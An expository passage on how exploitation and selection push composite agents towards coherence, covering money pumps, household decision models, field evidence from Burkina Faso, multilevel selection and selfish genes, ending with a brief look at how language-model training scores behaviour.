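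Their example of a firm considering a new plant suggests how this could work. Next year the plant will be worth $180 million in a good economy and $60 million in a bad one. (Nau and McCardle give the figures in dollars rather than millions of dollars, which doesn't affect the argument.) Building it now would cost $104 million. A licence would let the firm wait a year and build only if the economy is good, leaving it with $67.68 million in a good economy and nothing in a bad one. A manager who thinks the two are equally likely, and who discounts at the 20% return she expects on similar investments, values the licence at $28.2 million.

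But a share on the market will also be worth exactly three times as much in a good economy as in a bad one, $36 against $12. It costs $20, and the firm can borrow at 8%. By buying 2.82 million shares and borrowing $31.33 million of the price, the firm can get exactly what the licence would give it while spending only $25.07 million of its own money. The manager should therefore never pay more than that for the licence, whatever she thinks about the economy. She can decide consistently by using the market's price, without working out probabilities of her own.

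Nau and McCardle support the general claim with argument, not an experiment, and they present the idea that exploitation favours rational agents as conventional wisdom. That idea is plausible for people who quote prices for a living, but it is harder to extend to everyone else. A few alert traders can bring prices into line. A careless shopper who never compares prices then pays about the same as a careful one, so she loses little by her habits and has little reason to change them. A market that outsiders cannot exploit might therefore protect its inconsistent members from losses instead of correcting them.

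Nau and McCardle observe that most people avoid small bets, and take this as evidence that people's preferences have gaps. Avoiding small bets also protects people from bookmakers, so market pressure might never lead them to give up the habit and adopt exact probabilities.

The lessons also may not carry over to decisions that have no market. The manager can price the licence because a matching share exists, but she has no such guide when choosing between a safer factory and a quieter one. Nau and McCardle expect individuals to use foresight best within a fairly narrow range of familiar events, where selection has already shaped the rules they follow.

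## Do efficient households behave like a single consumer?

Economists have spent decades testing whether households behave like single agents. A household is a composite system whose members usually have different tastes but share at least some of their money. Surveys record what households buy as prices and incomes change, and economists can check those purchases for contradictions.

The simplest theory is the unitary model, in which the household has one utility function and pools its income. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1956 that this could happen if the members reached a consensus, and Gary Becker later argued that it could happen if one member's preferences prevailed. Either way, what the household buys should depend on its total income, not on who receives the money.

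The collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, assumes only that the household's choices are Pareto efficient. Such a household maximises a weighted sum of its members' scores each time it chooses, but the weights can change with prices and each member's income. For example, someone who gets a raise may get more say over the shopping. If the weights never changed, the household would choose exactly as a single consumer does.

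### Coffee and tea

Suppose one partner drinks only coffee, the other drinks only tea, and they spend $12 a week on both. One week, coffee costs $2 a bag and tea costs $1. The coffee drinker argues that her drink has become expensive and gets $10 of the budget, so the couple buys 5 bags of coffee and 2 of tea. The next week, the prices are reversed. The tea drinker makes the same argument and gets $10, so they buy 2 bags of coffee and 5 of tea.

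Each week's shopping is efficient, because the couple could not have bought more for one partner without buying less for the other. If each partner's score is the logarithm of the number of bags they get, the couple maximises a weighted sum of the scores in both weeks. The coffee drinker's weight is 5/6 in the first week and 1/6 in the second.

An observer who took the couple for one person would see a contradiction. In the first week, the couple spent $12 on 5 bags of coffee and 2 of tea. A single consumer who preferred 2 bags of coffee and 5 of tea could have bought them for $9 and had $3 left for more, so the observer would infer a preference for the coffee-heavy basket. In the second week, the couple spent $12 on the tea-heavy basket when the coffee-heavy one would have cost $9, so the observer would infer the opposite preference. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

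Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose a way to measure how bad such a contradiction is. Their money pump index for a cycle of baskets x₁, x₂ and so on, bought at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, is

Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

where the first basket comes round again after the last. The top line adds up how much more each basket cost than the next one would have cost at the same prices. The couple paid $3 too much in each week and spent $24 altogether, so its index is 6/24, or 25%.

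Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that the amount an exploiter could pump out of a consumer equals a measure of how far the consumer falls short of maximising utility. Suppose an observer assigns a dollar value to each of the couple's baskets. If he values them equally, the couple wasted $3 each week by not buying the cheaper one. If he values the coffee-heavy basket at $2 more, the couple wasted $1 in the first week and $5 in the second. The total is at least $6 whatever values he picks, and $6 is also the numerator of the index.

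### Testing couples with price changes

A price rise affects a consumer in two ways, by making one good more expensive than the others and by making the consumer poorer. Economists isolate the first effect by supposing that the consumer also receives just enough money to afford the old basket. If xᵢ is the amount of good i that the consumer buys, pⱼ is the price of good j and m is the consumer's budget, then the effect of a small compensated rise in pⱼ on purchases of good i is

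Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ × ∂xᵢ/∂m

These numbers form the Slutsky matrix. The matrix is symmetric (Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ) for anyone who maximises one utility function subject to a budget. A compensated one-cent rise in the price of tea then changes coffee purchases by the same amount as a compensated one-cent rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. With only two goods, symmetry holds automatically for anyone who spends the whole budget and responds only to relative prices, so a test of symmetry needs at least three goods.

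Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what an efficient household must satisfy instead. For two decision-makers, the Slutsky matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same list of numbers. The symmetric part describes how the household would respond to price changes if its weights stayed fixed. The other part arises because a price change also shifts the weights.

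Suppose the couple also buys biscuits, and all three goods cost $1. Moving one percentage point of weight to the coffee drinker makes the household buy 0.2 more bags of coffee, 0.1 fewer bags of tea and 0.1 fewer packets of biscuits. A compensated price rise moves 3 points of weight to her if it affects coffee, but moves 1 point away from her if it affects tea and 2 points if it affects biscuits. The shifts in weight then change the household's purchases as follows:

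| Purchases of | Coffee becomes dearer | Tea becomes dearer | Biscuits become dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Tea | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Biscuits | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The household buys 0.3 less tea when coffee becomes more expensive but only 0.2 less coffee when tea does, so its Slutsky matrix is not symmetric. Each column is still 3, −1 or −2 times the same list (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), because prices can change the balance of purchases between the partners only by changing one weight. A household with three decision-makers has two weights that can change independently, so its purchases can depart from symmetry in more complicated ways.

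Browning and Chiappori tested these predictions on surveys of household spending in Canada. Couples failed the symmetry test, but people living alone passed it, which makes it less likely that couples failed because of poor data or wrong equations. Couples also failed a test of income pooling, but the data did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

This last result is weaker evidence than the failure of symmetry. The collective model allows a much wider range of behaviour than the unitary one, and its condition on the Slutsky matrix rules out nothing unless the data cover at least five goods. The Canadian couples might be efficient, or inefficient in ways the test cannot detect.

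### Who receives the money

In the late 1970s, the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Families then started to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Married couples without children did not show a similar shift, so a general change in fashion or prices is unlikely to explain this. The unitary model predicts that the transfer would not affect spending, because moving money from one spouse to the other leaves their total income the same.

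A household that doesn't pool its income can still be coherent. If the weights depended only on who receives the money, the household would act like one consumer for any fixed division of income, but a different consumer for each division. Who gets paid is a hidden part of the household's state, like the ownership of the vegetables in Alice and Bob's market, and an outsider who can change it can steer what the household buys. The British government did this without persuading anyone to spend differently.

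If a household is efficient and its total spending is held constant, either partner's income can affect purchases only by changing how much weight each partner's preferences get. Suppose an extra dollar of the wife's income raises spending on children's clothes by 6 cents and lowers spending on alcohol by 3 cents. If an extra dollar of the husband's income lowers spending on clothes by 4 cents, it must raise spending on alcohol by 2 cents, because the ratio of the wife's effect to the husband's must be the same for both goods. The unitary model is more restrictive, because neither partner's income has any effect once total spending is fixed.

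Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, report that the vast majority of studies of household consumption do not reject efficiency. Their list includes studies from France, Indonesia, Ghana and the United States, as well as two from Mexico, by Bobonis and by Attanasio and Lechene, which used a government programme that pays cash to mothers. Duncan Thomas and a colleague had earlier found that Taiwanese households failed the test of the unitary model but passed the test of efficiency.

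### Manure in Burkina Faso

The strongest evidence against efficiency comes from farms. In much of rural Africa, members of the same household control separate plots, so researchers can see whether the household puts its labour and fertiliser where they produce the most. Udry (1996), in *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household*, checked this for 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso. Between 1981 and 1983, survey workers visited the households about every ten days and recorded each plot's inputs and output.

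The test relies on diminishing returns. The first load of manure adds more to a harvest than the tenth, so a household that puts nearly all its manure on one of two similar plots growing the same crop is wasting some of it. This is true whatever the members want, because a larger harvest could make all of them better off.

Udry compared similar plots on which the same household grew the same crop in the same year. Yields were more than 30% lower on the women's plots. Women did not seem to be worse farmers, since he could not reject the hypothesis that men and women used the same technology. But men worked about 650 hours less per hectare on the women's plots than on the men's, children worked less on them too, and virtually all the manure went to the men's plots. Udry estimated that households could have increased their output of these crops by 5.9% by spreading their existing labour and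 manure differently.

He considered several ways to reconcile these results with efficiency. Worse land did not seem to explain the gap, because women's plots were as good as men's or better in the respects the survey recorded. A reluctance to work on distant plots did not seem to explain it either, because the gap remained among plots within 100 metres of home. If women used their plots to teach their children to farm, the harvest figures would leave out part of what those plots produced. But one would then expect children to work more on their mothers' plots, and they worked less. The land might still have differed in ways the survey missed.

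Udry thinks the household gives up part of its harvest to guarantee the wife some income. Women usually gain access to land through marriage, and controlling her own plot secures that income in a way that her husband's word might not. The household would grow more if she exchanged some of her land for a financial asset with the same return, but no such asset was available, and there were almost no markets for renting land or hiring labour.

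Rangel and Thomas repeated the test with a 2014 survey from the same country. They again found lower yields on women's plots, but individual farmers also seemed to allocate resources inefficiently among their own plots. Since conflict between household members can't explain this, they suspect that plots differ in ways that farmers know about and surveys miss. They found no evidence of inefficiency in what the same households consumed, provided that they allowed for more than two decision-makers in complex households. Monogamous couples without adult sons at home behaved as if they had two decision-makers, and households with several wives as if they had up to three.

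The point about a farmer's own plots seems a serious objection to using yields as a test. It explains less well why almost no manure went to women's plots, unless women's land benefited much less from it. The evidence on consumption doesn't settle the matter either, because a household could waste part of its harvest and then divide the rest efficiently. Rangel and Thomas also mention a study of about 500 households in one province of Burkina Faso that found inefficiency in consumption. They object that it had no data on prices and assumed that what people buy does not depend on how much they work. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still describe the causes of the productivity gap as unresolved.

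### Efficient every week, wasteful over two

The couple who buy coffee and tea waste nothing in either week but do badly over the two weeks together. They could have agreed to give each partner $6 every week, whatever the prices.

| Rule | Coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1 | Coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 goes to the dearer drink | 5 coffee, 2 tea | 2 coffee, 5 tea |
| Each partner gets $6 | 3 coffee, 6 tea | 6 coffee, 3 tea |

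Each partner would then get 6 bags in one week and 3 in the other instead of 5 and 2. If they care equally about both weeks, each is better off for the same money. The contradiction also disappears, because each new basket would have cost $15 in the week the couple bought the other. With equal shares, the couple chooses like a single consumer who maximises the number of bags of coffee times the number of bags of tea.

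Like John and David's contract, this agreement needs enforcement, because by the second week the tea drinker has already had his 6 bags and would do better to argue for $10 again.

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, tested whether real couples keep such agreements. He compared two models of how a household's spending changes from one period to the next. In the first, the couple always follows a plan that was efficient when they made it, so their weights stay fixed. In the second, they cannot commit, so events that change their bargaining power can change how they divide their spending. The first model's equations are a special case of the second's, so Mazzocco could check whether households' spending fits the special case. His evidence went against it, so couples who are efficient at each moment may still be inefficient over their lives. *Commitment in intertemporal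 household consumption* (2010) develops tests for degrees of commitment between none and full.

A household can seem to change its mind when partners renegotiate, even if each partner's preferences stay the same. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) examined how much of households' apparent inconsistency over time renegotiation could explain. Their model kept each partner's preferences fixed but let partners differ slightly in patience, and it accounted for the choices of 98.4% of the households in their sample.

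The figure is impressive, but the data covered only a short period, and households have few chances to contradict a flexible theory in a few observations. The behavior of nearly all these households can be explained as bargaining between coherent people, but this doesn't establish that bargaining is the true explanation, since people might also have changed their own minds.

### How much do inconsistent households lose?

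Echenique and colleagues calculated the money pump index for 494 households in a Midwestern American city, using two years of food purchases at four supermarkets. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for cycles among up to four periods. They found contradictions in 396 households. The typical index was about 6%, which is $12.80 a month for a household that spends the average $213 on food.

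Even this may be too high, because the data record shelf prices, not what people paid after using coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors about as large as the usual variation in discounts could explain the contradictions, and found none too large to explain this way. The test tends to be lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the contradictions were too large to explain. So many of these households may have been coherent.

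Disagreement between members is probably not the main cause of the contradictions. Indexes were higher for smaller, older, poorer and less educated households. If the contradictions came mostly from partners and children competing over the shopping, we might expect larger households to do worse. A larger household's purchases may also average out its members' changes of mind.

Even when members disagree a great deal, the index stays small if prices change little, because the money at stake in switching between two baskets is the change in prices multiplied by the difference between the baskets. Suppose the partners disagreed just as much, and the couple still switched between 5 coffee and 2 tea and 2 coffee and 5 tea, but the dearer drink cost only $1.10 and the other $1. Each basket would cost $7.50 at the prices when they bought it and $7.20 at the other prices, so the index would be 0.60/15,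 or 4% instead of 25%.

### Who could exploit them?

Echenique and colleagues call the exploiter in their index fictional. To make his $6, he would need to buy coffee when it was cheap, store it and sell it to the couple when it was expensive, and do the same with tea. But anyone who could do this could sell to other shoppers at the same prices, so he would not need an inconsistent couple. The index therefore measures how far a household departs from the behaviour of one consumer, not how much money anyone could take from it.

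A seller who can set the couple's prices is better placed to profit from their inconsistency. Suppose the only shop in town buys both drinks at $1 a bag and charges $2 for coffee and $1 for tea. The couple spend $10 of their $12 on whichever drink is more expensive, so they get 7 bags and the shop makes $5. A couple who always split the budget equally would get 9 bags, and the shop would make $3. The shop makes more from the inconsistent couple because its high coffee price leads them to spend more on coffee. If a rival opens and sells both drinks at $1, either couple gets 12 bags, however they divide the money.

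Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Safety in Markets*. Competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even consumers who have unusual preferences over time and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour, and whom a monopolist could exploit. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that when trading has costs, a sequence of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is plausible only if that person misjudges what they will do later. A couple could make this mistake by misjudging each other. The coffee drinker might accept $2 this week because she expects $10 the next, and then find that her partner does not act as she expected.

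A determined exploiter could find the contradictions in a household's purchases without much difficulty. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) shows that calculating the average or median money pump index over all of a household's cycles is computationally hard for large datasets. With 26 periods, there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles. But an exploiter needs only one, and 395 of the 396 inconsistent households contradicted themselves between just two periods. He would, however, have no way to charge each household its own prices while keeping it from shopping elsewhere.

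The losses in Burkina Faso can occur without anyone exploiting the households. They are missed gains, like the veto committee's, and competition may not remove them if neighbouring households waste just as much. Udry estimates that villages could have grown 13% more by moving labour and manure between households, more than twice the gain from moving them only between plots within each household. A broker could have arranged such exchanges and kept part of the gain, but almost nobody hired workers or rented land, so the broker would have had to create those markets first.

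## When does natural selection shape the whole and suppress its parts?

Natural selection can make groups of animals, cells or genes work better as wholes only if some groups leave more descendants than others. If every group wastes the same share of its resources, none falls behind the others and the waste can continue. Selection also acts within each group, where it may favour members that do well at the group's expense.

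### Losing in every group and winning overall

Suppose one group of 100 animals has 80 cooperators and another group of 100 has 20. An animal's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves, is 10 plus 10 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it cooperates. Offspring take after their parents.

| | Cooperators' fitness | Others' fitness | Total offspring | Cooperators' share before | Cooperators' share after |
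|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 17 | 18 | 1,720 | 80% | 79% |
| Group 2 | 11 | 12 | 1,180 | 20% | 19% |
| Both groups | 15.8 on average | 13.2 on average | 2,900 | 50% | 54% |

The cooperators' share falls in each group but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators has more offspring. If both groups had started with 50% cooperators, the share would have fallen to 48% in each group and overall.

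The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. This is the form used by Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*:

Change in average p = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average over groups of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is 1 if member j of group i is a cooperator and 0 if not, wᵢⱼ is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness, and pᵢ and wᵢ are the averages of these for group i. A covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The first term, between-group selection, is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring. The second term, within-group selection, is negative if cooperators have fewer offspring than other members of their own group.

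In the example, the first term is 5.6 percentage points and the second is −1.1, which add up to the rise of about 4.5 points. If both groups have 50% cooperators, the first term is zero and the second is −1.7.

Cooperation neither spreads nor declines when the groups have about 34% and 66% cooperators. Differences between the groups then account for a tenth of the total variance in cooperation, and biologists can interpret this fraction as the relatedness of group members. Each cooperator loses 1 and gives its group a total of 10, so cooperation spreads if 10 times relatedness is more than 1. This is a version of Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory. Gardner and Grafen say that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process.

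The Price equation can attribute a change to between-group selection even when belonging to a particular group has no effect on fitness. Suppose speed helps a deer outrun predators and have one extra offspring, but makes no difference to the rest of its herd. If two herds contain 80% and 20% fast deer, the equation attributes 36% of the increase in speed to between-group selection. The biologist George Williams called this a herd of fleet deer, as opposed to a fleet herd of deer. *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) considers another method, contextual analysis, which tests whether a group's make-up affects its members' fitness once their own traits are taken into account. By that test, there is group selection among the cooperators but not among the deer.

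The cooperators' gains would not last if the groups never mixed or founded new groups. Their share falls within each group every generation, so the other animals would eventually take over both groups. Selection can keep favouring good groups only if something keeps producing groups that differ from one another and whose members are alike.

### How groups became individuals

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in a 1995 book that life became complex through a series of major transitions. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* lists among their examples the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes, the origin of animals, plants and fungi from single cells, and the origin of colonies from solitary individuals. After each transition, units that used to reproduce independently could reproduce only as part of a larger unit.

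Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, distinguishes transitions that united relatives from those that united strangers. Animal bodies and insect colonies began with relatives. The complex cells of animals and plants began when one microbe engulfed an unrelated one, whose descendants became the mitochondria that now supply the cell with energy. Several mechanisms keep the parts of these wholes from competing with one another:

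- Single-cell bottlenecks. An animal grows from one fertilised egg, so nearly all its cells carry the same genes. If a single animal founded each group in the earlier example, every group would consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of others. Starting with equal numbers of each, cooperators would rise from 50% to 66% in one generation, with no selection inside groups.
- Fair meiosis. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. It normally gives each of an animal's two copies of a gene an equal chance of reaching an offspring, so a gene can usually leave more copies only by helping the animal to have more offspring.
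- One-parent inheritance. Mitochondria have their own genes, and offspring usually inherit them from their mother alone. This prevents mitochondria from two parents from competing within one cell.
- Policing. In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so even workers that never mate can have sons. In some species, workers destroy one another's eggs or attack workers whose ovaries are developing.

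Policing can benefit the individual worker. By the usual measure, a worker shares 1/4 of her genes with a son of the queen, 3/8 with a full sister's son and 1/8 with a half-sister's son. If the queen has mated with ten males who have fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker shares an average of 0.15 of her genes with other workers' sons. Every worker then passes on more of her genes if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons. If the queen mated once, the average is 3/8, and a worker passes on more of her genes if the colony raises other workers' sons.

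Relatedness may not be the main reason for policing, however. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts it with an explanation based on efficiency, in which workers who lay eggs reduce what the colony can produce. A research summary, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), says that workers police to make the colony more efficient and not purely because of relatedness. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that data from one family of wasps show the most policing in groups with the lowest relatedness. The two explanations are compatible, since both relatedness and the cost to the colony affect how many of a worker's genes survive.

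Biologists also disagree about how much conflict the transitions had to overcome. According to Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma thinks conflict had little to do with their origins. If an insect's parents mate only with each other for life, it is on average as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring. It then gains from staying to help whenever this produces more siblings than the offspring it gives up, so there is no conflict to resolve. Bourke agrees about the first multicellular bodies, because their cells were clones. But he thinks insect colonies did face conflicts at the start, mainly over whether another female could replace the founding queen.

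A whole seems to need less relatedness among its parts once a transition is complete than it did when the transition began. Permanent worker castes have arisen only where queens mated once, but queens in many of these lineages now mate with several males. Twyman and Gardner (2026) explain in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* that if workers can't reproduce, selection still improves the colony as long as they are at all related to the queen.

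### Genes against the rest of the genome

Meiosis is not always fair. Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that the rest of the genome, which he called the "parliament of genes", would usually suppress them. Genes that lose from the harm far outnumber those that gain, so a mutation that stops the harm is more likely to arise.

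Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this argument with mathematical models and simulations. They consider a gene that distorts some trait of the organism and thereby reaches more than half of its offspring. Suppose it reaches 80% of the offspring but reduces their number by 30%. An ordinary gene copy reaches half the offspring, so for every 100 offspring a normal animal would have, the ordinary copy gets into 50 and the distorter into 56. The distorter spreads until every animal carries it. It then has no ordinary copies left to displace, and every animal has 30% fewer offspring than before.

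Now suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome can switch off the distorter but reduces the animal's offspring by 10%. Carriers of this suppressor lose 10% instead of 30%, so the suppressor spreads. The distorter then loses its advantage and disappears.

A distorter that lowered its carrier's fitness by only 5% would go unsuppressed, because suppressing it would do more harm than tolerating it, as with the trading firm's small losses. But in Scott and West's models, stronger versions of a mild distorter usually replace it, because they are passed to even more offspring. The distorter therefore tends to evolve until it does enough damage for a suppressor to spread.

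Suppression also takes time, since the right mutation has to occur. Scott and West call the genes that would gain from a particular distortion a "cabal". If θ is the cabal's share of the genome and k is the size of the distortion, the average distortion over a very long period is approximately

k × θ / (1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters per gene) / (rate of new suppressors per gene)

This is because new distorters can arise only within the cabal, while suppressors can arise anywhere else. The size of the genome cancels out, and so does its overall mutation rate. If the last two rates are equal, the distortions work out as follows:

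| Cabal | What it would favour | Share of the genome | Average distortion, as a share of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of a fruit fly | More sons | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus in women | More daughters | 4% | 4.2% |
| Mobile rings of DNA in the bacterium *E. coli* | More production of substances that neighbouring cells share | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The second row shows that removing one conflict can create another. Inheriting mitochondria only from mothers stops the two parents' mitochondria from competing, but it also means that mitochondrial genes gain nothing directly from sons.

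Distortion can be low on average and still persist for long periods. In one calculation, Scott and West assume a million genetic sites, with one new distorter or suppressor per site every 100 billion generations. If the cabal makes up 4% of the sites, a distorter would appear about every 2.5 million generations and last about 100,000 generations before its suppressor arose.

These results come from models, and they depend on suppression reducing an organism's fitness very little. Scott and West support that assumption with a suppressor in flies that destroys the RNA copies of a gene that skews the sex ratio. Destroying those copies probably has little effect on the fly's fitness.

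The genome also seems to be free of the majority cycles that made the committee of three exploitable. Most genes pass to sons and daughters alike, so they gain when the organism has more surviving offspring. The minority of genes that gains from distorting a trait differs from trait to trait, but the majority that loses is nearly the same each time. If many genes gained from distorting one trait and many others gained from distorting another, we would have no reason to expect the suppressors to push the organism towards one consistent goal.

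### Where suppression fails

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) uses these males as an example of meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. They produce far fewer working sperm than normal males, but every working sperm carries that X, so the trait could evolve even though it does the fly no good.

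Scott and West's argument doesn't cover every such gene. Some driving genes gain by sabotaging rival sperm and would gain nothing from changing the animal's other traits. An example is the Segregation Distorter in another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. It gets an unfair share of the sperm, but any harm it does to the fly's health is bad for the gene too, so it has no lasting conflict with other genes over the fly's other traits.

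*Ancient gene drives* reports that some driving genes have neither taken over their populations nor disappeared, and may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. This is evidence against quick suppression, though it is compatible with Scott and West's finding that distortion is small on average.

Cancer is natural selection among the cells of a body. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide too fast leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and the tumour they form grows until it harms the body. Bourke points out that the danger increased as bodies evolved to have more cells. Cancer researchers often describe tumour cells as cheaters and the body's defences as policing, according to *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*.

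Cancer does less damage over evolutionary time than over one lifetime, because a tumour normally dies with the body it grew in and the next body starts from one cell. This single-cell bottleneck makes the new body's cells alike at the start and discards most of what selection among the old body's cells produced. It can't discard a driving gene, which passes through it in the sperm.

### When a whole has one purpose

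Okasha uses these failures to explain when biologists may treat an organism as an agent. Biologists often say things like "a rat kills deformed pups because it doesn't want to waste resources on them." This is a metaphor for what the behaviour evolved to do. Okasha thinks the metaphor is useful only if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually leaving descendants.

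The fly that kills half its sperm lacks this unity in one respect, and so does an ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, as the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. No single goal of the ant's explains both this climbing and the foraging that keeps it alive. But most of an organism's traits do fit together, and Okasha concludes that talk of its goals captures a real pattern.

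Gardner and Grafen give a stricter, mathematical test for groups. They treat a group as an agent whose goal is to maximise its expected number of offspring, and ask whether this correctly predicts how gene frequencies change. They look for six links between the group's goal and these changes. One is that if every group is doing as well as it can, no new gene can spread. Another is that if no gene is changing in frequency and no new gene could spread, every group is doing as well as it can.

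| Kind of group | Links that hold |
|---|---|
| Members are clones | 6 of 6 |
| Members differ genetically but all expect equally many offspring | 4 of 6 |
| Members differ genetically and can compete | 0 of 6 |

In the second kind of group, an improvement may need several new genes together. If those genes are rare, they may never meet in one group, so a population can stay stuck with a worse arrangement. Twyman and Gardner suggest that all six links might hold if we assume instead that new groups can arrive ready-made, for example by migration.

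Twyman and Gardner also found that all six links hold for a colony with one queen and sterile workers, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. One link holds only trivially if the workers' genes matter but the workers are unrelated to the queen, because selection then cannot act on those genes. If workers can lay eggs or there are several queens, all six fail. Colonies in which one queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction are rare, and biologists have described them only in some stingless bees and ants.

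No real group meets the ideal exactly. Gardner and Grafen accept this but say the idea is still useful where selection within the group is negligible, as it is for most traits of honeybee colonies. They say the same of individual animals, in which meiosis isn't always fair.

Okasha and Paternotte object that the test depends on what counts as selection. Gardner and Grafen count only changes in genes that are already present, so no selection can occur within a clone. Grafen had earlier also counted changes that would occur if suitable genetic variation arose. Under this broader definition, a clone can fail the test if some members leave more descendants than others, and the clearest adapted groups are those whose members all have equal reproductive prospects. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the definitions, but cancer suggests that the broader one is a better guide to how secure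 a whole is, because clonal cells are aligned only until one of them mutates.

Others think Gardner and Grafen's test is too strict. Clarke's *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* compares it with Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's test, which counts a trait as a group adaptation if it evolved mainly because of selection between groups. Cooperation in the first example passes Sober and Wilson's test, since between-group selection is about five times as strong as within-group selection, but it fails Gardner and Grafen's because selection within the groups has not stopped. The stricter test seems better for deciding whether a whole has one goal. Someone who thought that group 1 was trying to have as many offspring as possible would expect its share of cooperators to rise, but it falls.

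Sober and Wilson also accuse Gardner and Grafen of contradicting themselves. Gardner and Grafen say that group adaptation requires an absence of selection on individuals, but also that all adaptations are adaptations of individuals, which must come from selection on individuals. Clarke thinks the contradiction disappears if "selection on individuals" can mean either selection within a group or selection across the population. In the example, cooperators do worse than the other members of their own group but better on average across the population, with 15.8 offspring against 13.2. A trait can evolve through selection across the population even when there is no selection within groups.

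The two sides also disagree about whether policing is itself a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen say it can't be, because a group only becomes an adapted unit after policing has suppressed its internal competition. Sober and Wilson reply that selection between groups can favour members who punish cheats, even when punishing harms the punisher. Clarke points out that policing has to come first only on Gardner and Grafen's definition. The bees at least show that parts can be brought into line before there is a whole with one goal, because each worker's policing can benefit her own genes while making the colony more unified.

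When the parts are fully aligned, it may not matter whether one describes the parts or the whole. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, says that a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium can be seen as acting to spread its own genes or as part of the body's response to infection. Both descriptions give the same predictions.

Even a whole with one evolved purpose may not make coherent choices. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey. They seem to plan the route in advance, but experiments found that they follow a rule of thumb based on the horizontal lines they can see. Someone who rearranged those lines could presumably send a spider the wrong way repeatedly. Selection would remove this weakness only if something in the spider's normal surroundings exploited it.

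Competition between wholes therefore isn't enough to give a whole one goal. The deciding factor seems to be whether its parts can do well in ways that don't depend on the whole doing well. A cell in an animal's body has almost no way to do this, because its genes reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm. A worker bee can do it if she can lay eggs that survive, and a driving gene can do it as long as no suppressor stops it. Firms compete with each other too, but an employee can profit from a decision that ruins the firm and then take another job. Selection can remove such opportunities if they harm most of the parts more than preventing them would, and if the right mutation or rule arises. Otherwise, wholes can compete for a very long time without any of them acquiring a single goal.

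## What pressure towards coherence do today's AI systems face, and at which level?

Training resembles natural selection in that it scores behaviour and changes whatever produced it. Being exploited can therefore push an AI system towards coherence only if a sure loss lowers a score that is used to change the system. This depends on whether the system is one trained network, many copies of one network, or a team of different models and tools.

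### What changes a network's weights

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word of existing text. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise that score. Later, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which scores every answer with a single number. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network produces answers that the reward model scores higher.

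Both methods mostly score one answer at a time, whereas a bookmaker needs at least two inconsistent answers to make a sure profit. Suppose a network puts the chance of rain at 70% in one conversation and 40% in another. Training penalizes this mismatch only indirectly, if developers score each forecast against the weather. Pettigrew's argument implies that saying 55% both times would then earn a better total score whether or not it rained. Pressure to be accurate can therefore make a network more coherent even if nobody exploits its inconsistencies.

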